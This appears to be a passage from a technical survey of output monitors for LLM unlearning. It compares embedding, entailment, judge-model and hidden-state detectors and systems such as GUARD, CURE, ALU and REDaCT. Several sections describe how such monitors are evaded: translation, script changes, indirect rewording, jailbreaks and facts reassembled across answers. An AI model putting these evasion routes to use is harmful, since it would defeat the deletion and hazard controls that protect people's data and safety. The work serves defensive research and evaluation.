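The cosine similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The monitor flags the response if the similarity is above a chosen threshold. GUARD makes this kind of comparison word by word as the model generates text.

However, embeddings also reflect topic, style and wording. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists small edits that change what a sentence states but leave it almost identical, such as swapping the subject and object, attaching an adjective to a different noun or adding a negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about research grants, in which funding either "may be available" or "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96. Negating one version raised the similarity to 0.98, so the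 contradictory pair scored higher than the pair that agreed.

*Focus On Facts* (2026) paired each text with a rewrite that kept its facts and a near-copy that changed one of them. The embedding model placed the rewrite closer to the original in only 0.42% of cases, and the near-copy's similarity to the original was 0.165 higher on average. Fine-tuning the model on such examples raised the success rate to only 29.37%.

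*MOLDCAST* (2026) reports almost the opposite result. Its test uses real Wikipedia edits that reverse the verdict on a claim, most of which change a number or a name. The embeddings placed the contradicting sentence closer to the query than a paraphrase for only 1.2% of queries. The paraphrases probably explain the difference. The researchers made them by translating each sentence into another language and back, and kept only those that preserved every number and capitalised word. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. People negate a sentence by adding or swapping a word, but they restate it by replacing many words, so a test that doesn't account for this confuses differences in wording with differences in meaning.

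These experiments all use general text, and they suggest that embeddings would do reasonably well on "Hsiao's father works as a civil engineer" and badly on "Her father designs bridges". A monitor also needs a single similarity threshold that works for every fact, which is harder to find than a correct ranking of one pair. A threshold low enough to flag the sentence about bridges may also flag the one about a chef.

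High similarity also does not prove that a model has disclosed anything. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), researchers steered the model Pythia-2.8B away from copying its training text word for word. With weak steering, exact copies became rarer, but the share of outputs that were similar to the original without copying it exactly (a cosine above 0.8) rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. These outputs may be reworded copies or just plausible continuations on the same subject, and the researchers warn that their measure cannot distinguish the two. *ParaPO* (2025) describes a similar pattern in work on copyright, where training a model against literal copying did little to stop it reusing a book's events and characters. Neither experiment involved unlearning, but both suggest that suppressing exact copies can leave many similar outputs for a meaning-based monitor to catch.

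### Testing one claim at a time

A long response can contain one forgotten fact among many harmless ones, and a single embedding of the whole text may obscure it. The monitor can instead split the response into individual claims and, for each claim, find the most similar facts in its reference record. A classifier then estimates whether the claim entails any of these facts, meaning that if the claim is true, the fact must be too.

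One sentence can entail another without the reverse being true. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) discusses the sentences "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick". If the first is true, the second must be too, but a sick dog need not be a chihuahua. Suppose the forgotten fact is that a woman's father is a civil engineer. A monitor that checks whether the response entails this fact will catch "Her father has been a civil engineer for thirty years" but miss "Her father works in engineering", which gives away part of the answer. Checking whether the fact entails the response will catch the partial answer, but it will also flag sentences that reveal very little, such as "Her father has had a job".

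"Her father designs bridges" fails a strict entailment test in both directions, because someone who designs bridges could be an architect and a civil engineer could work only on roads. The monitor would have to accept claims that make the fact very likely without guaranteeing it. This again requires choosing a threshold, although a classifier trained for entailment should at least easily reject the chef example.

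Splitting text into claims causes errors of its own. The monitor can't check the claim "Her father designs bridges" until it has replaced "her" with the right name, which may appear only in the question. Splitting can also separate a statement from the words that deny it. Testing claims one by one misses any fact that a reader could infer only by combining several.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, split the forgotten answer, rather than the response, into facts. A language model then grades whether the response discloses none, part or all of each fact. An answer giving both parents' jobs contains two facts, so a response that reveals only one is an incomplete disclosure. This method suits unlearned models that give partial answers.

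Both versions depend on finding the right facts to compare, and embeddings have little advantage over ordinary word search in doing this. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* compares embeddings with BM25, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. For TOFU's 20 forgotten authors, the top five results included the right fact 98.62% of the time with BM25 and 99.08% with embeddings. The search used both the question and the response, and the responses came from a model that had not unlearned anything, so they would have contained many matching words.

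Research on plagiarism also supports word search as a first step. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025) describes a task from PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, in which participants took paragraphs paraphrased by language models and matched them to their sources in scientific papers. The organisers wrote in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) that marking the exact boundaries of a copied paragraph means less as the paraphrasing gets heavier. They therefore planned to have a model write documents from one or more sources, and to make finding those sources a separate task. According to *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026), several teams relied mainly on variants of BM25, a word-search method, and often combined them with embeddings. Word search may work here because names and technical terms tend to survive rewriting, but it would not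 work for a response that avoided all of them.

### A language model as judge

A general language model can do the comparison. It receives the question, the forgotten answer and the response, and judges whether the response conveys that answer. It can use background knowledge to connect designing bridges with civil engineering without a hand-written rule.

The verdict may be a plain yes or no, as in the tests by Singh and colleagues, or a grade. *Leak@k* (2025) gives a three-grade scale for WMDP. The top grade is for responses that explicitly support the correct answer, the middle grade is for relevant knowledge that does not directly support it, and the lowest is for uninformative or unrelated text. A monitor for hazardous knowledge might reasonably flag the middle grade. In the case of Hsiao's father, flagging it would block harmless answers about her family.

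Several teams have compared the verdicts of model judges with those of people on forgotten material. Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge answers to questions about historical events, then showed six human evaluators 360 of its verdicts and asked whether each was correct. The judge matched the human verdicts much better than ROUGE-L did, and all six evaluators agreed on 96.7% of the answers. The test was fairly easy because the correct answers were only a word or a short phrase. The evaluators also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have swayed them.

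Longer answers seem to be harder to judge. Skow and colleagues compared their judge, Qwen3.5-27B, with one human rater, who did not see the judge's verdicts, on 192 forgotten facts from TOFU. The table below includes Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance.

| What the judge and the human had to agree on | Agreement (%) | Kappa | Judge's rate minus human's (percentage points) |
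|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact: none, partial or full | 81.8 | 0.64 | not applicable |
| Whether the answer disclosed every fact in full | 94.7 | 0.86 | −4.1 |
| Whether the answer disclosed anything | 88.6 | 0.77 | −11.4 |

The judge was good at recognising complete disclosures but missed many partial ones. Its estimate of how often the model disclosed anything was 11.4 percentage points too low, with a 95% interval from 6.2 to 17.9. That is a serious weakness in a monitor for an unlearned model. However, the sample was harder than usual because half of it consisted of answers on which Qwen3.5-27B and a second judge, GPT-5.4, had disagreed. Such answers made up only 8.8% of the full set. The answers also came from a model with one billion parameters, so many may have been confused.

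Agreement between two models is weaker evidence, because both could make the same mistake. In *REDaCT* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same one of four labels for 94% of 100 responses from unlearned models. Correlation with human scores also leaves some doubt, because a monitor has to decide on individual responses, and a judge can be wrong about some of those even when its scores correlate highly with human ones. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports such a correlation between a judge's scores and those of five experts on 1,080 items.

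People are not always a reliable standard either. In Wahle's work on plagiarism, trained models identified plagiarised Wikipedia text with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for people. For scientific papers, the figures were 66.5% and 55.7%. Accuracy depended more on the type of text than on whether a person or a model was reading it. Comparing a short answer with a known fact is easier, so these results don't transfer directly, but they suggest that both a model judge and the people checking its decisions could miss reworded technical material.

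A working filter also needs a rule for when the judge fails. In one of their tests, Singh and colleagues got no usable verdict for just over 1% of the responses, because Gemini replied with something other than yes or no or the request failed. They dropped these responses from their results, but a filter must either show such a response to the user or withhold it.

### Answers in another language

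A translation can disclose forgotten text while sharing almost no words with it. This is a realistic risk, since *OWL* (2025) shows that language models can recall memorised books across ten languages. Skow and colleagues found a similar problem after unlearning. They tested RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal representation of forget-set text, by measuring how probable the model still made the correct answers. RMU lowered this probability to the retain model's level in the language used for unlearning, but closed only 63.5% of the gap on average in other languages.

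Even a change of script can be enough to recover an unlearned fact. In one example, the researchers made a model unlearn a fact using Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet, with answers in the usual Hindi script. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for a question in the Latin alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Hindi script.

A monitor can translate each response into English before comparing it with the reference record, or use a judge that reads many languages. Skow and colleagues told their judge to count a disclosure even if the answer was in the wrong language. They also tested translation quality, which gives some idea of how much meaning survives translation. They translated questions and answers from English into 54 languages and back. The median cosine similarity between the original and the result was 0.955, but seven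 languages fell below 0.79, the cut-off for unusually poor results. A threshold that works in English could therefore miss disclosures in languages that the translation system handles badly.

### Reading the model's internal states

A classifier can also detect signs of disclosure inside the model. Before a language model writes its first word, it computes hidden states for the whole prompt. *ISACL* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used these states to predict whether the model was about to copy from a copyrighted book. ISACL makes its prediction before there is any output, so it is not strictly an output monitor, but it could run alongside one.

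To build the training data, the researchers had a model continue passages from well-known novels. They scored each continuation by its ROUGE-L overlap with the real next passage, labelled the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% as copying and an equal share of the lowest-scoring as safe, and discarded the rest. They averaged the model's last-layer hidden states over all the tokens in each prompt and trained a small neural network to predict the label from this average. One version of the network also received an embedding of the real next passage, which the system retrieved from a database. The table gives this version's accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

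| Model | Top and bottom 10% | Top and bottom 20% | Top and bottom 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.37 | 83.26 | 77.11 |
| Llama-2-13B | 93.23 | 86.52 | 80.03 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.00 | 95.05 | 94.48 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 98.98 | 83.25 | 78.01 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 93.76 | 87.27 | 84.86 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the method took about 0.06 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.43 seconds to generate the text and compare it with the original. It also did much better than asking a language model to predict copying from the prompt, which gave accuracies between 50% and 65%. That result is weak evidence about the judges described earlier, because they read the finished response.

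The accuracies are probably higher than a real system would achieve. They fall as the test includes less extreme cases, and even the hardest version leaves out the middle 40% of passages, which a deployed monitor would have to handle. The database contained every test passage, so it always supplied the correct reference. The researchers also split the data at random, so passages from the same novel could appear in both training and testing, and the network may have partly learned to recognise particular books. They also tested Llama-3.1-70B on books published in 2025, after its training, but no continuation scored above 0.20, so the classifier had no examples of copying to find.

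Copying without the original wording was much harder to predict. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that copyright law can also protect elements like narrative structure and relationships between characters, which are hard to detect with measures of overlap and embedding similarity. Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B write stories, then used study guides and summaries to measure how much the stories reused characters and events from known novels. Accuracy in predicting this reuse ranged from 47% to 53% across three prompts without a reference, and reached at most 63% for characters and 56% for events with one. The dataset was small, but these results are close to guessing, and detecting a reworded personal fact is more like this task than like detecting literal copying.

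Unlearning would add another problem that Zhang and colleagues did not test. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that an unlearned model's hidden states can contain an answer that the model no longer gives. A classifier that detects the answer there may raise an alarm even if the response would not reveal it. Unlearning also changes the hidden states, so the developer would probably have to retrain the classifier after every deletion request that alters the model.

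## Blocking text during generation and rewriting it afterwards

A system that can recognise a forgotten fact also needs a way to keep it from the user. *GUARD* describes a system that stops the model from writing the fact. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* describes CURE, which lets the model finish and then withholds or rewrites the answer. Neither system changes the weights of the model it protects, and the researchers tested both on models that had not unlearned anything.

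### Banning phrases as the model writes

GUARD first checks whether the question concerns the forget set. It runs the question through a language model, averages the hidden states of the second-to-last layer and gives the average to a small classifier. If the question does not concern the forget set, the model answers normally. Otherwise, GUARD finds the closest entry in the forget set and takes the answer stored there, and GPT-4o mini picks out the phrases the model must not write. For "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?", the stored answer is that he is a civil engineer, so the blocked phrase would be "civil engineer".

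The model writes its reply with beam search, which keeps several unfinished versions of a sentence (seven in GUARD) and extends each with its most probable next tokens. GUARD adds two penalties to every extension. The first is for exact wording. GUARD stores the forbidden phrases in a trie, a tree in which phrases that begin with the same tokens share a branch, so it can quickly count how many of the latest tokens match the start of a phrase. If that number is L, the penalty is

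- P_token = ∞ if the tokens complete a forbidden phrase,
- P_token = a·L if L is below a limit β,
- P_token = 0 otherwise.

The second penalty is for similar meaning. GUARD computes the cosine similarity between the last word and each forbidden phrase and takes the highest value, s:

- P_meaning = ∞ if s is 0.5 or more,
- P_meaning = b·s otherwise.

Here a and b are constants that set the strength of the penalties. The cost of an extension is

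C = −log P(next token) + P_token + P_meaning.

Beam search keeps the extensions with the lowest costs and discards any with an infinite penalty.

Suppose the model has written "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a", and gives "civil" a probability of 0.9 and "teacher" a probability of 0.01. Their negative log-probabilities are 0.11 and 4.61, so without penalties GUARD would strongly prefer "civil", which has the lower value. It is unclear how the penalties change this, because the paper's formula and text disagree. According to the text, β is 1, so any match rules out an extension, and GUARD would reject "civil" immediately. Under the formula, a one-token match that does not complete a phrase gets no penalty, so GUARD would not block anything until "engineer", and the model could still write "civil servant". The meaning check may reject "civil" anyway if the word is similar enough to "civil engineer".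 It allows "teacher" if its similarity is below 0.5. In the researchers' test, the model answered that Hsiao's father "is unemployed".

The meaning check looks at one word at a time rather than comparing whole statements. It would block "Her father designs bridges" only if "designs" or "bridges" scored at least 0.5 against "civil engineer". Lowering the threshold would catch more related words but also ban more harmless ones. With OPT-2.7B, a threshold of 0.3 cut the ROUGE-L overlap with the forgotten answers from 0.43 to 0.22. A retain model scored 0.42, so the lower threshold removed wording that even a model without the data would have used.

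### Why a refusal scores badly

The researchers tested GUARD on TOFU with Llama-2-7B and two forgotten authors. The table gives some of their results. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the forgotten answers.

| System | Forget quality | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0000045 | 0.985 |
| Retain model | 1 | 0.408 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0068 | 0.482 |
| Instruction not to disclose | 0.0005 | 0.592 |
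| Fixed refusal | 0.0002 | 0 |
| GUARD | 0.1649 | 0.391 |

The fixed refusal represents an ideal output filter, which the researchers assumed detects every sensitive answer without error and replaces it with "I'm not sure". It discloses nothing, yet its forget quality is lower than that of a written instruction that often failed to stop the model from disclosing answers. For example, when asked about Hsiao's father, the instructed model still replied that he is a civil engineer.

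This is because forget quality measures similarity to the retain model, which answers questions rather than refusing. It says that Hsiao's father is a respected teacher. Training on TOFU made it answer every question about an author, so it makes something up when it lacks the information. "Unemployed" is therefore closer to its behaviour than "I'm not sure". On the MUSE news questions, where a lower score means less overlap with the forgotten answers, the ideal filter did better than GUARD, scoring 0.3 out of 100 against 4.9.

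Forget quality also depends on the number of questions. The statistical test behind it finds the largest gap, D, between the cumulative distributions of the two models' scores. With n questions for each model, the p-value (the forget quality) is about

p ≈ 2e^(−nD²).

Two authors give 40 questions, so GUARD's forget quality of 0.1649 corresponds to a gap of 0.25 from the retain model, and the refusal's 0.0002 to a gap of about 0.48. GUARD's forget quality falls to 0.000018 with 10 forgotten authors and 0.00000057 with 20, both far below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Its gap from the retain model did not grow, though, and is 0.24 for 10 authors and about 0.2 for 20. The smallest forget set has too few questions for the test to detect a gap of this size.

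Removing the exact-wording check raised the gap from 0.25 to 0.30, and removing the meaning check instead raised it to 0.40, so the meaning check seems to contribute more. Reducing the number of versions in the beam search from seven to five, or from five to three, changed the gap by one fortieth each time, the smallest possible change with 40 questions. Banning every word in the forgotten answer gave the same forget quality as banning selected phrases, but ROUGE-L fell to 0.018, so a high forget quality doesn't guarantee that the answers still read like the retain model's.

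### When the first check misses a question

GUARD applies its penalties only if the classifier flags the question. If the classifier doesn't flag "What career does the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books pursue?", the model can answer "civil engineer", and no later step checks the output.

The TOFU scores above could not reveal this weakness because the researchers had trained the classifier on the same questions, and it made no errors on them. Each question also matched itself in the search, so finding the right stored answer was trivial. The researchers tested both steps separately on reworded questions. For the 20-author forget set, the classifier missed 1.0% of paraphrases, and the search found the right entry for 90.7%. If these errors are independent, GUARD has the right list of phrases for about 90% of paraphrased questions. Adding a slower model to re-rank the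 search results would raise this to about 95%. In the remaining cases, GUARD might retrieve a different fact about Hsiao, ban "Taipei" and let "civil engineer" through.

GUARD's classifier raised many more false alarms in an outside test than in GUARD's own evaluation. *CURaTE* (2026) tested it on three benchmarks. In the first stage, the classifier caught 96% of the questions it should have flagged, but only 28% of the questions it flagged concerned the forget set. *GUARD* reports false-positive rates of 1% or less, so the classifier may transfer poorly to other data. *CURaTE* points out that the damage is limited because GUARD bans only the retrieved phrases. A false alarm on a question about a retained author might only stop the model from calling someone a civil engineer.

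Other systems that act only on flagged questions have the same blind spot. The one in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) compares the question's embedding with stored clusters. If it finds a match, it rotates the hidden state at one layer to steer the answer away from the forgotten content. Otherwise, the model runs unmodified. *ICCU* found that both its own filter and a trained classifier handled ordinary paraphrases well, so these may not be the main danger. Questions that leave out the person's name are probably harder to detect.

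### Checking a finished draft

CURE lets the model draft an answer, then uses BM25 to search the list of forgotten facts with both the question and the draft. The question about a Taiwanese author's father contains no name, but the model answers that he "is a civil engineer", and the search can use those words to find Hsiao's record.

A corrector then receives the question, the draft and the most relevant records. The corrector is the original model with a small set of additional weights that CURE switches on only for this step. It first decides between two tokens, one for a leak and one for no leak. If the model's scores for these tokens are z_leak and z_noleak, CURE detects a leak when

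σ(z_leak − z_noleak) > τ, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The left side is the probability that the model would choose the leak token if it had to choose between the two. For example, scores of 3 and 1 give σ(2), or 0.88. The threshold τ sets how high this probability must be.

If CURE finds no leak, the user gets the draft unchanged. Otherwise the corrector writes a new answer. In the paper's example, it changes the occupation of Hsiao's father to "a renowned artist" when the user asks about her by name and to "a chef" when the user describes her instead.

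### Training the corrector

The corrector needs training only once. To handle a new deletion request, the provider adds a record to the list. This works because the training examples teach the corrector to compare the draft with the records in its prompt. The same draft appears once with records that contain its information, labelled as a leak, and once with similar records that do not, labelled as no leak, so the corrector cannot get both right by memorising which facts to avoid.

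In the first stage of training, the corrector learns to make this decision and to reproduce a safe rewrite. The rewrite becomes more probable, but the original answer may remain too probable as well. The second stage therefore trains the corrector to prefer the rewrite y* to the draft y₀. Each text y receives the reward

r(y) = log p(y) / min(|y|, |y₀|),

where |y| is its length in tokens. Dividing by the shorter length discourages overlong rewrites. The main part of the loss is

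−log σ(β[r(y*) − r(y₀)] − γ).

The researchers set β and γ to 2.5, so the value inside σ is positive when the rewrite's reward exceeds the draft's by more than 1. For texts of equal length, that requires the rewrite to be on average at least 2.7 times as probable per token. Other terms in the loss preserve fluency and the ability to detect leaks.

Preference training usually compares the new model with a fixed copy of the old one to preserve its language. CURE leaves out this comparison because the old model still contains the facts that the corrector should avoid.

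Most of the benefit comes from the first stage. The original model, Zephyr-7B, answered 49.5% of the WMDP questions correctly. An untrained corrector reduced this to 32.0%, the first stage to 2.4% and the second to 1.3%.

### Results on forgotten authors

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and TOFU's 20 forgotten authors. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 400 direct questions as five indirect ones and judged the answers. The last column gives the ROUGE-L score for questions about retained authors, where higher is better.

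| Method | Leakage, direct (%) | Leakage, indirect (%) | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.25 | 15.60 | 0.995 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 2.05 | 0.540 |
| DPO (trained to refuse) | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.542 |
| NPO | 8.50 | 3.15 | 0.486 |
| RMU | 4.00 | 14.55 | 0.991 |
| Instruction to forget | 58.50 | 22.35 | 0.865 |
| ECO | 12.75 | 13.85 | 0.980 |
| CURE | 2.25 | 4.80 | 0.995 |

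RMU and ECO work reasonably well on direct questions but barely help with indirect ones. RMU makes the model produce a jumble of words and numbers when a question names Hsiao, but the model replies that her father is a civil engineer when the question describes her without naming her. ECO scrambles the prompt when a classifier flags the question, and this classifier has the same difficulty as GUARD's because it must recognise the subject from the question alone. Gradient difference, DPO and NPO leak less than CURE on indirect questions, but they also ruin many answers about retained authors.

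Indirect leakage is low even for the original model because most of these questions could be about several people. For example, when asked about the father of "a notable Azerbaijani fiction writer", the model described someone other than the forgotten author. CURE reduced disclosures from 312 to 96 out of 2,000. The retain model gave 72 apparent disclosures (3.60%) through lucky guessing. Subtracting these leaves about 24 for CURE and 240 for the original model.

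On direct questions, CURE's leakage rate was far below the retain model's 23.75%, because CURE checks for the right answer and then avoids it. For example, one forgotten fact is that the author Elvin Mammadov draws inspiration from the rich culture and bustling life of Baku. The retain model's guess was close to this, while CURE's answer named the city's nightlife, markets and mix of architecture.

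CURE's scores also hardly changed when the researchers made 20 successive requests to forget more material, because each request alters only the list of records. NPO made the model almost useless after a few requests, while RMU's utility score fell to about 75% of the original. CURE's final list was still small, so the experiment doesn't show how well the search would work with millions of entries.

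### Results on hazardous knowledge

CURE's results on WMDP look even better. With Zephyr-7B, it reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 62.45% to 0.08%, on cybersecurity from 41.77% to 3.22% and on chemistry from 44.12% to 0.49%. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 54.5%. NPO, RMU and ECO also scored very low on WMDP, but mainly because they rarely chose one of the four options. CURE still gave a valid option more than 96% of the time.

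However, the researchers could not obtain the documents normally used for unlearning in WMDP, so they put the test questions and their answers in the forget set, which gave CURE the exact answer to every question. The result shows that CURE can avoid answers listed in its forget set. If a user asked about a hazardous procedure that wasn't in the set, CURE would have no record to compare with the draft.

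The same limitation applies to a test in which the model had to forget economics but keep econometrics. CURE lowered the economics score from 54.94% to 0.48% and left the econometrics score unchanged at 43.86%. The list contained every economics question in the test and none of the econometrics questions, which makes such precision easier. With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, CURE was nearly as good at avoiding WMDP's correct answers, but its share of valid replies fell from 93–98% to about 86%.

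### How far the evidence for CURE goes

The corrector was trained on questions similar to those in the tests. Its training data came from 1,800 questions about TOFU's retained authors and 6,508 multiple-choice science questions. The forgotten authors were different people, but their profiles had the same format, and the training questions included indirect versions written with the same instructions as the test's indirect questions. The science questions had the same format as WMDP's. It is unclear how the corrector would handle other kinds of text, such as news articles or medical records.

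GPT-4o was also used both to create training data for CURE and to score its results. It wrote the leaking drafts and their safe rewrites for the TOFU training data. Because its rewrites often failed to remove everything, the researchers labelled them with their GPT-4o leakage judge, then used the same kind of judge to score CURE. If GPT-4o misses a certain sort of partial disclosure, the corrector may have learned to produce it without lowering its score. This is a realistic concern because Skow and colleagues found that another model judge missed many partial disclosures. The judge's verdict was a majority vote over repeated runs (five in one passage of the paper, three in another), which reduces random errors but not systematic ones. A sample of answers graded by people would give stronger evidence.

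The drafts also stated the facts clearly, whereas an unlearned model might write "her father worked on roads and, I think, structures". That draft shares fewer words with the record and gives the corrector less to recognise.

CURE can catch leaked content only if its search retrieves the matching record. The corrector is instructed to answer "No" if the records in its prompt do not support the draft, even if the draft is true. If Hsiao's record is missing from the search results, the corrector should pass "Her father is a civil engineer" unchanged. If the search's 98.62% success rate holds for direct questions, failed searches could account for up to 1.4 percentage points of CURE's 2.25% leakage, more than half of it. The paper does not separate these failures from the corrector's.

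The search would probably fail more often on a draft such as "He designs bridges", which shares no words with "civil engineer". If the question doesn't name Hsiao either, BM25 has few useful words to match. Most TOFU authors have a question about their parents' work, so even the word "father" matches many records. Retrieving more records would help, but the corrector would then have to read a longer list. Adding an embedding search could help with paraphrases and translations.

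CURE does not check the corrector's rewrite, so a failed rewrite goes straight to the user. A second pass through the same corrector would be simple to add, but it might repeat the mistake.

### Using several model calls

Sanyal and Mandal (2025), in *Agents Are All You Need for LLM Unlearning*, add such a second check and avoid training a corrector. Their system, ALU, splits the work among four model calls, which they call agents:

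1. The first agent answers the question with no restrictions.
2. The second looks for direct or indirect references to anyone on a list of names, and writes five edited versions of the answer for each person it finds.
3. A critic, GPT-4o, scores every version from 1 to 5 for removing the person and keeping the answer useful.
4. The last agent averages the scores of the best few versions. If the average is at least 4, it combines their best parts into a final answer. Otherwise it refuses.

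In one ALU example, the question is how Viktor Krum enjoyed the Yule Ball in the Harry Potter books, and the name to remove is Hermione Granger. The question doesn't mention her, but she was Krum's partner at the ball. ALU can edit her out and still describe the evening. The critic gives low scores to needless refusals, so the system should refuse only when editing fails.

ALU stores only names, whereas CURE stores facts. A list of names is easier to compile and contains less sensitive information, but the second agent has to identify the person an indirect reference describes. A model that has learned the books can connect Krum's partner with Hermione, but one that has successfully forgotten Hsiao cannot connect "a Taiwanese leadership author" with her name. If ALU serves as a second layer behind an unlearned model, the agent that checks the answer probably has to be a different model that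 retains the material.

With Qwen-2.5-14B and TOFU's 20 forgotten authors, ALU lowered the overlap with forgotten answers from 0.945 to 0.057, while a single-model filter based on Thaker and colleagues' work lowered it only to 0.263. ALU also did better on retained authors, scoring 0.761 against the filter's 0.562, though 0.761 suggests that it still altered many answers it should have left alone. Its retained score was 0.986 on a dataset about real historical people, possibly because the agents can more easily distinguish people who appeared in their original training data.

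Sanyal and Mandal also tried indirect questions about Harry Potter characters. GPT-4o rated how well each system protected the forgotten characters. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the single-model filter's score fell from 8.1 for plain questions to 4.5 for indirect ones, while ALU's stayed at 9.5. The paper describes a 1-to-5 scale, but some of these scores are above 5, so they may be out of 10. GPT-4o was both ALU's critic and the judge, which creates the same problem as in CURE's evaluation.

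The researchers argue that ALU resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions) because the first agent has no restrictions to defeat, and the later agents clean up its output. This division of work is sensible, but the second agent also reads the user's question, so an attack could still target it directly. Jailbreaks lowered ALU's score from 9.5 to 8.0, which the researchers attribute to poorer answers. They write that they saw no indirect leakage in any setting, but their test with 1,000 names found a few indirect references.

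ALU's near-perfect WMDP scores mainly show that its detection step worked and are little evidence of how well it edits. When ALU detected a listed subject in this test, it skipped the critic and the final agent and had another agent pick an option at random. Accuracy fell to between 24.8% and 26.3%, almost exactly what guessing would give.

ALU was more likely to detect listed people who were not mentioned when it used a smaller model. With 75 names on the list and 100 questions unrelated to any of them, ALU with a three-billion-parameter Llama model withheld information in seven cases. None of the larger models had a significant problem. ALU also needs at least four model calls when it finds a name. CURE rewrites only flagged drafts and took about a third longer than the original model in its test.

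### Refusing, editing or inventing

GUARD and CURE usually replace a forgotten fact with a false one, and the user has no way of knowing. This is harmless for Hsiao, who is fictional. But a real person who asks a company to forget their father's profession may object if the model then describes him as unemployed. Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI over more serious false statements. CURE's two answers about Hsiao's father also contradict each other, so a user who asks twice may become suspicious. When the forgotten material is hazardous, an invented instruction could endanger someone who follows it.

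*REDaCT* describes a system that tries to replace recovered content with a refusal. A small classifier checks the model's text sentence by sentence, reading each sentence together with the question and up to two sentences before it. When the classifier detects a fact the model was meant to forget, REDaCT discards that sentence and everything after it, then inserts a short sequence of trained vectors at that point. These vectors act like extra words in the prompt and steer the model towards a refusal. The classifier checks the new text too, and REDaCT can repeat the process up to three times.

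The researchers tested REDaCT on a version of TOFU for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their judge found no disclosures in the final answers for any of the three forget sets, and every answer was a coherent refusal. They also wrote new questions that each drew on about three of the original ones. The answers again disclosed nothing, and 93% to 100% were refusals. These questions test how well REDaCT handles new wording, but they may still include the fictional author's name.

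The results for the original questions may be too favourable, because the researchers trained the vectors on the model's reasoning about those same questions. They also trained a separate classifier and set of vectors for each forget set. A provider that receives deletion requests every week would find this less convenient than adding a record to CURE's list. The researchers suggest keeping separate vectors for each request, but have not tested this.

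*REDaCT* counts an invented answer as a failure, while forget quality counts a refusal as a failure. The two measures can therefore rank two systems in opposite orders even when both protect the same facts equally well. Ordinary unlearning also does badly by REDaCT's standard. After gradient ascent on the two larger forget sets, about 94% of the answers that disclosed nothing were invented. A provider therefore has to decide what users should receive before choosing a measure.

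Refusal can reveal that the subject is on the list, and it can discard a useful answer because of one sentence. If someone asks for a reading list on leadership and the model adds a note about Hsiao's family, deleting the note is better than refusing the request. If the question is only about her father's profession, deleting the answer leaves nothing, so an honest refusal is better. A system could combine the two by editing when the rest of the answer still makes sense and refusing when it does not. ALU comes closest to this, but its design does not prevent an agent from filling the gap with invented content.

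Editing also requires the system to find the words that disclose the fact. The REDaCT paper warns that its classifier may struggle when the information is spread over several sentences, because the system can't act until the classifier flags one of them. An answer might say in one paragraph that Hsiao's father worked for the city's bridge department and in another that everyone there was an engineer. Neither sentence alone states his profession, so the system may find nothing to remove.

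## Forgotten facts reassembled from harmless pieces

A monitor that checks claims or answers one at a time can miss a fact that follows only from several of them together. Suppose a model must forget that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer but may still state three other facts, which are made up for this example:

1. Hsiao's father worked in the design office of Taipei's bridge department.
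2. Everyone in that office had passed the city's Grade A examination.
3. Only civil engineers can take the Grade A examination.

The forgotten fact follows from all of these facts together, but not from any one or two of them. Facts 2 and 3 do not mention Hsiao, so a monitor that searches for her name would miss them.

If all the pieces appear in one answer, the monitor only has to test the claims together. If the model spreads them over a long conversation, or across several accounts that one person controls, the monitor also needs a record of earlier answers. In either case, some pieces may be remnants of the forget set, and the monitor could block those individually.

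Blocking individual pieces does not work if a reader can deduce the forgotten fact from facts the model should keep. Each of those facts is a legitimate answer that a retain model would also give. An ordinary check can catch the sentence if the model writes "so he is a civil engineer", but it is harder to deal with a reader who draws that conclusion without the model's help.

### What the monitor would have to compute

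Let C be the claims a reader has already received, N the claims in the new answer, B the background knowledge that the developer assumes readers have, and F the forgotten fact. The new answer completes a disclosure if

C ∪ N ∪ B entails F, but C ∪ B does not.

Whether the monitor should block a sentence depends on what the reader has already seen. It should block fact 3 for a reader who already has facts 1 and 2, but allow it for someone who has only asked about the examination.

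It also depends on B. If the city publishes its examination rules and the office's entry requirements, facts 2 and 3 are background knowledge, and fact 1 discloses the profession by itself. Assuming too little background knowledge lets such disclosures through, while assuming too much blocks answers that most readers could not have used.

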